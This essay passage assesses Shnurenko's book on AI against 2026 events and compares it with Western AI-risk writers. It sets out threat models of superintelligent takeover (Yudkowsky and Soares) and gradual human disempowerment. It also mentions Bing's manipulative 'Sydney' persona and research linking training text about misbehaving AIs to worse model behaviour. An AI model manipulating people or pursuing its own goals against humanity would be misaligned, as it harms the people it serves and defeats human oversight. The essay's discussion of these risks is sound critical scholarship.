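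The Bulgarian series that includes Shnurenko's book is weak evidence that he is a conspiracy thinker. His book is number 21 in the series, which also contains G. Edward Griffin's *The Creature from Jekyll Island*, which presents the American central bank as a bankers' plot, and Daniel Estulin's book on the Tavistock Institute, a British research body that he accuses of mass mind control. But the series also includes two standard works by well-known scholars, William McNeill's *The Rise of the West* and Immanuel Wallerstein's *Historical Capitalism*, and number one is by Klaus Schwab, whom Shnurenko attacks. The selection reflects what the publisher thinks its customers will buy more than how Shnurenko reasons.

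More importantly, his main argument, which ends in the digital Leviathan, would be no weaker without the doubtful passages. It relies on estranged people, platforms that measure them and owners who profit, all of which can exist without a plan to reduce the population or a fund manager who wants to control physics.

### Three forecasts and late 2026

An alarmist would be expected to overestimate what machines can do. Only one of Shnurenko's four main forecasts, the one about war, is frightening. In the other three, he expects less of the technology than its makers do.

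Shnurenko expected warfare to be the first main use of AI and writes in the preface that in the next war the smart things will kill us. The alarming part of this forecast has largely come true, so it can't be called hysterical. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

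The words "first" and "main" are harder to defend. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, mostly for writing, advice and office work. Advertising and recommendation systems were using machine learning on a huge scale well before that. Shnurenko himself thinks AI was already steering people through their phones in 2020, which implies that its main use came earlier and was civilian.

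Shnurenko thought self-driving cars would work only in tightly controlled conditions. Many engineers agreed, but later evidence contradicts this view. *Waymo Says Its Robotaxis Crash Far Less than Humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. Waymo compared its first 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found 82% fewer crashes involving injury.

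The forecast was partly right. Waymo chooses its cities and maps them in detail beforehand. In November California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Human drivers rarely misread a situation like that. But San Francisco on a weekday is not a controlled environment, and a forecast loose enough to allow for half a million rides a week in such places would have been useless.

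His best forecast was that virtual worlds would produce modest results. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its faith in them. Its virtual and augmented reality division lost more than 55 billion dollars between 2021 and 2024, and most people still don't own a headset. He was more sober on this subject than the preface writer, who had worried about a "5G nirvana" in which people's lives become so virtual that they change places with film heroes.

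AI companions reached people through ordinary chat windows instead. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, as Shnurenko would expect, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out such a friend. About 93% of all the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. The preface claims that technocrats are erasing the personalities of children and teenagers and writing on them as if on blank paper. That claim is much too strong given the 93% figure, and here the charge of alarmism does apply to him.

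### Why he thinks strong AI is impossible

Shnurenko's last forecast is that nobody will ever build strong AI, because it is impossible in principle. This is bolder than his other forecasts, since a single machine could refute it even after long engineering delays, which cannot confirm it.

His main reason is that knowing depends on experiencing, the point he makes with Mary and her black-and-white room. In the 2020 article, Shnurenko even writes that no human cognition can take place without consciousness. He also uses older examples. John Locke wrote that someone who has never tasted a pineapple has no idea of its flavour. In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers, who knows everything about how substances combine but is still surprised the first time he smells something foul. On this view, a computer is always in the archangel's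 position, with a description of things but no experience of them.

*The Demon Within* also has a section on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only handles symbols according to rules, doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

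The standard reply is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not know what the characters mean. Defenders of the reply say a second understanding might exist in the man's head without his knowing, which is at least odd. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years without agreeing.

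Shnurenko's forecast doesn't depend on whether Searle's argument works. Searle assumes in his story that the answers are perfect. If his argument works, it shows that a machine could converse as well as a person without understanding anything, so it can't also show that no machine will converse that well. Broad's example of the archangel has the same drawback, because the archangel has never smelled anything but would still be better at chemistry than any living chemist.

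Searle also used the words "strong AI" differently, to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His argument attacks that claim. If Shnurenko means the same, what machines can do in late 2026 has not refuted him, because it doesn't show whether they feel or understand anything. Some people who build them share his doubt. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

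But if strong AI means a machine that can do what human intelligence does, the forecast looks poor. In the preface Shnurenko mocks the idea that genius has become unnecessary and that connecting sensors to a processor is enough to replace an Einstein or a Leibniz. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've Been Drinking Wine in My Kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

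Nine days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space of the ordinary (separable, complex) kind maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) in *Has an Artificial Intelligence Solved the Invariant Subspace Problem?*

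The proofs also weaken a contrast Shnurenko draws in the preface between mathematical logic and statistical models. He regrets that AI has moved from the first to the second, and he suspects technocrats of wanting to replace theory with piles of data. But the systems that wrote these proofs grew out of statistical models, and they produced logic that a checker can verify line by line.

He could still say that this isn't general intelligence, and for now he would be right. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, which still fell short on most projects. But if general intelligence were impossible for machines in principle, their results should level off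 somewhere, and such a rise within about a year doesn't look like levelling off.

Shnurenko makes another argument in the article that the proofs don't refute. He objects to thinkers who treat only mathematical descriptions as real. Such descriptions are impersonal, he says, while the word "science" implies a scientist, somebody for whom the result means something. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but it can't find the argument interesting. People chose the invariant subspace problem and cared about it for decades, and mathematicians will decide what the answer is good for. This is a reason to want conscious beings in science, but not a reason to expect that machines without consciousness will fail at the work.

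## How his views compare with those of Western writers on AI risk

Shnurenko does not believe in strong AI, so his views are closer to those of Western writers who worry about what companies and governments do with weaker machines than to those of the writers who fear strong AI most. None of these writers is known to have discussed him, and he names none of them in the preface or chapter headings of *The Demon Within*. The comparisons that follow are therefore this report's own.

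### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and mean the title literally.

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes, and they see no reason why the human brain should be the upper limit of that ability. Engineers at AI companies adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful system made this way to have goals, though not the intended ones. They compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, yet humans went on to invent sweeteners without calories.

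A superintelligence with unintended goals wouldn't need to hate people to destroy them, because it would want matter and energy for its own purposes and people would be in the way. Yudkowsky said on a podcast quoted in ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats* that something "very, very powerful and indifferent to you" generally destroys you, on purpose or as a side effect. They also don't think anyone has to know how the machine would win. The Aztecs could not have foreseen guns, and a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting any of the moves.

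*The end is nigh* (2025), a review in The Spectator Australia, grants that the book explains current models well but complains that it leaves out the essential explanation of why safeguards would inevitably fail and why the machine would necessarily kill us. This is a fair criticism of the book's certainty. The comparison with evolution makes unintended goals likely, but it doesn't show that every attempt to correct them must fail.

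Shnurenko would object much earlier, since he denies that a machine can have general intelligence at all. In his preface, he treats the clever machine that wins people's trust and then strikes as an image from the cinema, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But his reason for the denial, that knowing requires experience, doesn't count against a definition of intelligence based on predicting and steering. Both sides agree that the machine would not care. Yudkowsky considers this a reason to fear capable machines. Shnurenko, who asks whether the smart things that live for us will also suffer and die for us, takes it as a sign of what machines cannot do.

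Shnurenko would ban the worst technologies one by one, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence everywhere. In their book they suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and MIRI offers a draft treaty on the book's website. A court could apply such a rule, since inspectors can count chips. Enforcing it worldwide would require an authority that monitors the world's computing and bombs the data centres of countries that cheat. The Spectator Australia's reviewer thinks this could start a nuclear war. Shnurenko's objection would be that people were again handing power to a Leviathan in return for safety. Such a treaty would also leave alone today's phones and feeds, which are what he wants to restrain.

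### The prophecy that fulfils itself

Another reason Shnurenko distrusts predictions of machine rule is that he thinks the people who make them hope belief will bring it about. He writes in the preface that their motto is "there is no other way". In his view, they leave humanity able to negotiate only the terms of its surrender.

This criticism fits Elon Musk much better than Yudkowsky. A few pages earlier, Shnurenko mentions Musk's proposal to join people and computers in one system. A prophecy fulfils itself when belief in it leads people to bring it about, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that their prediction is conditional, since their title begins with "if". Anyone who believed the whole of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would refuse to build the machine.

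Some influential people believed only half of what Yudkowsky had been saying for years. According to The Spectator Australia, he helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and Sam Altman has credited him with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. These founders accepted that superintelligence was possible and enormously important, and then set out to build it. Shnurenko's worry about effects is therefore justified here, even though his suspicion about motives is not.

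He doesn't mention another mechanism in the preface, which is that language models learn from what people write, including about AI. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text and found that those given more documents about misbehaving AIs behaved worse in tests, while those given more about well-behaved AIs behaved better. This is a reason to be careful about training data, but hardly a reason to stop warning people, since a developer can leave a warning out of the data and still read it.

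### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe much more like Shnurenko's. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, these systems would no longer need people, and people would lose much of their power to steer them.

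Their example is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in the same position. It could also use AI to watch its citizens and break up protests before they grew, without relying on police officers who might refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues most resemble Shnurenko in what they say about culture. They argue that harmful ideas have always needed living people to carry them, so an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Machines that create and spread ideas for one another would remove that limit. The people they describe end up as "passive consumers of culture", with AI systems supplying their news, advice and company, and are nearly identical to Shnurenko's consumers of "content".

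Western writers also have an example that makes Shnurenko's synthetic unconscious a little less vague. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and at times manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The models store and reproduce a shared image, and researchers can test for it, but nobody has shown that it influences people without their awareness.

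Shnurenko differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over blame. He writes of beneficiaries who want control, while they expect people to lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking", because a company that keeps slow and expensive humans in charge will lose to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. The difference matters in practice, because removing a guilty elite would help only if its successors faced different incentives. Incentives also offer an alternative to his claim that somebody is regulating the population. In the worst case Kulveit and colleagues consider, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. This scenario is speculative, but it explains how such harm could happen without anyone intending it.

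In *The Handover* (2023), the British political theorist David Runciman treats states and corporations as artificial agents to which people gave up control long before computers. If he is right, the digital Leviathan is less new than Shnurenko thinks, and people have some experience of living with earlier forms of it. Ushkin reviewed the book for a Russian sociology journal in *Leviathan 2.0* (2024).

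Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires machines that can compete with people in almost every role, including judgement and companionship, but not a superintelligence or a sudden leap. Shnurenko's principle seems to rule out such machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. Shnurenko doesn't need that assumption, since the devices of 2020 were enough for his hacked man. But he has to explain why people would defer to machines less capable than they are, and his explanation relies on estrangement. In his account people lose the will to decide before they lose power, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account they first lose their usefulness.

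Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems acquire, strengthening human control and learning to align whole societies as well as single machines. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a state that protects its citizens from harmful AI culture gains power over how they see the world. Russia's new test of "traditional values" carries this risk. Shnurenko's decentralized networks avoid it, but companies on such a network would still compete to replace people.

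### Zuboff and the raw material

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, makes an argument that does not depend on future machines. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2019) describes an economic order that "claims human experience as free raw material" for prediction and sale. Shnurenko uses almost the same image in his preface. He fears that Russia will become a digital province, valued only as a supplier of the "new oil", human behaviour branded Urals after Russia's main export grade of crude. He adds a colonial relationship to the metaphor, while Zuboff's raw material comes from users everywhere.

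They disagree about what the companies do with it. Zuboff calls their power "instrumentarian" and distinguishes it from totalitarian power, which was aimed at possessing people's souls. An instrumentarian company doesn't care what its users believe as long as they behave in the way it has sold to other businesses. Her example is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game in which players hunt for virtual creatures in real streets. Businesses paid to have attractions placed at their doors, and players went there. Shnurenko, by contrast, asks whether the task of smart things is to penetrate and break us in order to control us "from within". The 2020 experiment with Facebook's feed fits Zuboff's account better, because the altered feed changed what users did more than what they thought.

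He may have read her. The Russian translation appeared only in 2022, according to a review in the Moscow journal Neprikosnovenny Zapas, but he could have read the 2019 English edition if, as his publisher says, he wrote for English-language outlets. But many people were calling data the new oil by then, so the shared metaphor is weak evidence that she influenced him.

Zuboff blames a small group of companies and the governments that let them grow. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff, 2025), the Russian edition of a later work, traces the whole system to a retreat of democracy. Her remedy is therefore political, since legislatures can regain the control they gave up. Shnurenko also supports data protection law, but he has less reason to expect much from voters, because in his view many of them would be "hacked men".

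### Crawford and the supply chain

The parallel with the Australian researcher Kate Crawford is far more specific. In 2018 she and the artist Vladan Joler published *Anatomy of an AI System*, an essay and a large diagram that follow one Amazon Echo speaker from the mine to the scrap heap. The essay opens with a cylinder in a room and someone talking to Alexa, then moves to the lithium under Bolivia's salt flats. It retells a legend that the salt flats came from the tears and milk of a volcano, Tunupa. It goes on to discuss tantalum, the underpaid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and the user as a "resource". Crawford and Joler also calculate that a child in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos, at the top of their "extraction pyramid", made in a day.

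The subtitle of *The Demon Within*, "Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence", is also the title of a chapter. Its sections cover, in order, Amazon, the tears of "Tunipa", the tantalum wars, the mechanical Turks and the user as a resource. In his preface, Shnurenko describes a supply chain that includes a talking cylinder and a Congolese mine and ends with Bezos. He writes there that a whole pyramid of resources, knowledge and labour stands behind the industry.

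The chapter and the essay share so many details, including the volcano, that he probably knew the essay or something based on it. The headings don't show whether the chapter credits Crawford and Joler, and retelling a well-known essay is normal in a popular book. Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* cannot be the source, because it came out in 2021, after he had signed the preface.

Crawford and Shnurenko use the material differently. Crawford sees the mines, the low wages and the concentrated power as the harm itself, and she wants people to organize against them and to refuse some uses of AI altogether. She blames an industry and the states that work with it, and her argument would hold even if machines never improved again. Shnurenko sees the supply chain as the physical part of something whose worst effects are on the mind. Better pay for miners and cleaner batteries would meet many of Crawford's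 complaints, but would not help the hacked man Shnurenko describes.

### Harari's hackable animals

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had been talking about hacking humans at Davos since 2018, seems a likely source for the phrase "hacked man". In January 2020, months before Shnurenko wrote the book of that name, Harari told the World Economic Forum at Davos that people were "no longer mysterious souls" but "hackable animals". The Sociable's *Hackable humans can become godlike or fall to digital dictators* (2020) reports that he also warned of data colonies and a "useless class". One section of *The Demon Within* is about "dataism", a word that Harari made popular as a name for faith in data, but neither the preface nor the contents list mentions him.

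Harari and Shnurenko both talk about hacking humans, but they disagree about what humans are. Harari put his warning as a formula, B × C × D = AHH, in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data gives the ability to hack humans. Because the terms are multiplied, all three are needed. According to The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* (2018), he also holds that organisms are algorithms, so hacking a person means understanding that algorithm better than the person does. Shnurenko thinks this picture of people is part of the damage. Harari further argues in *Homo Deus* that intelligence is separating from consciousness, so machines could outdo people without feeling anything. Shnurenko's theory of knowledge rules this out.

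Critics disagree about whether Harari is warning against this future or promoting it. Spiekermann (2022), in *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick*, treats *Homo Deus* as a milestone in making transhumanism respectable. But Harari's Davos speeches were plainly warnings. He blamed an arms race between America and China, and said that a technological invasion of the mind threatened people more than a foreign army did, as Lazaroff reports in *The human mind is in danger of being hacked*. He wants international cooperation and rules on who owns data. He also advises people to get to know their own minds before an algorithm does, and meditates himself. On that point he is closer to Shnurenko than any of the others are, because self-knowledge is an obvious cure for estrangement.

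### Whether criticism only helps the system

Shnurenko accepts that attentive readers can learn something from serious English-language books on these subjects, but he believes the books mainly give the system feedback. If he is right, we would expect companies to respond to criticism by fixing the product and carrying on.

Western critics of AI sometimes do help companies improve their products, much as Shnurenko would predict. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed people's sex from photographs. IBM's system misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. IBM and the other companies tested then cut their error rates. But in 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, which is harder to describe as improving a product.

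Emotion recognition is a better test, because he says smart devices read people's moods. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research and found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to feelings. That year the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, called for a ban on using emotion-recognition software in important decisions about people. The American recruitment company HireVue later dropped facial analysis from its video interviews, and in 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw its tools for reading emotions from faces.

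The law also changed. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly required that people be told when such a system was in use. The final Act of 2024 bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble cites serious concerns about their scientific basis, the point Barrett and colleagues had made. The ban has applied since February 2025. Other pressures surely contributed, and the software remains legal in many other places. Even so, legislators banned the product in those settings instead of helping companies improve it, and a Russian opponent of digital schooling could ask for the same ban.
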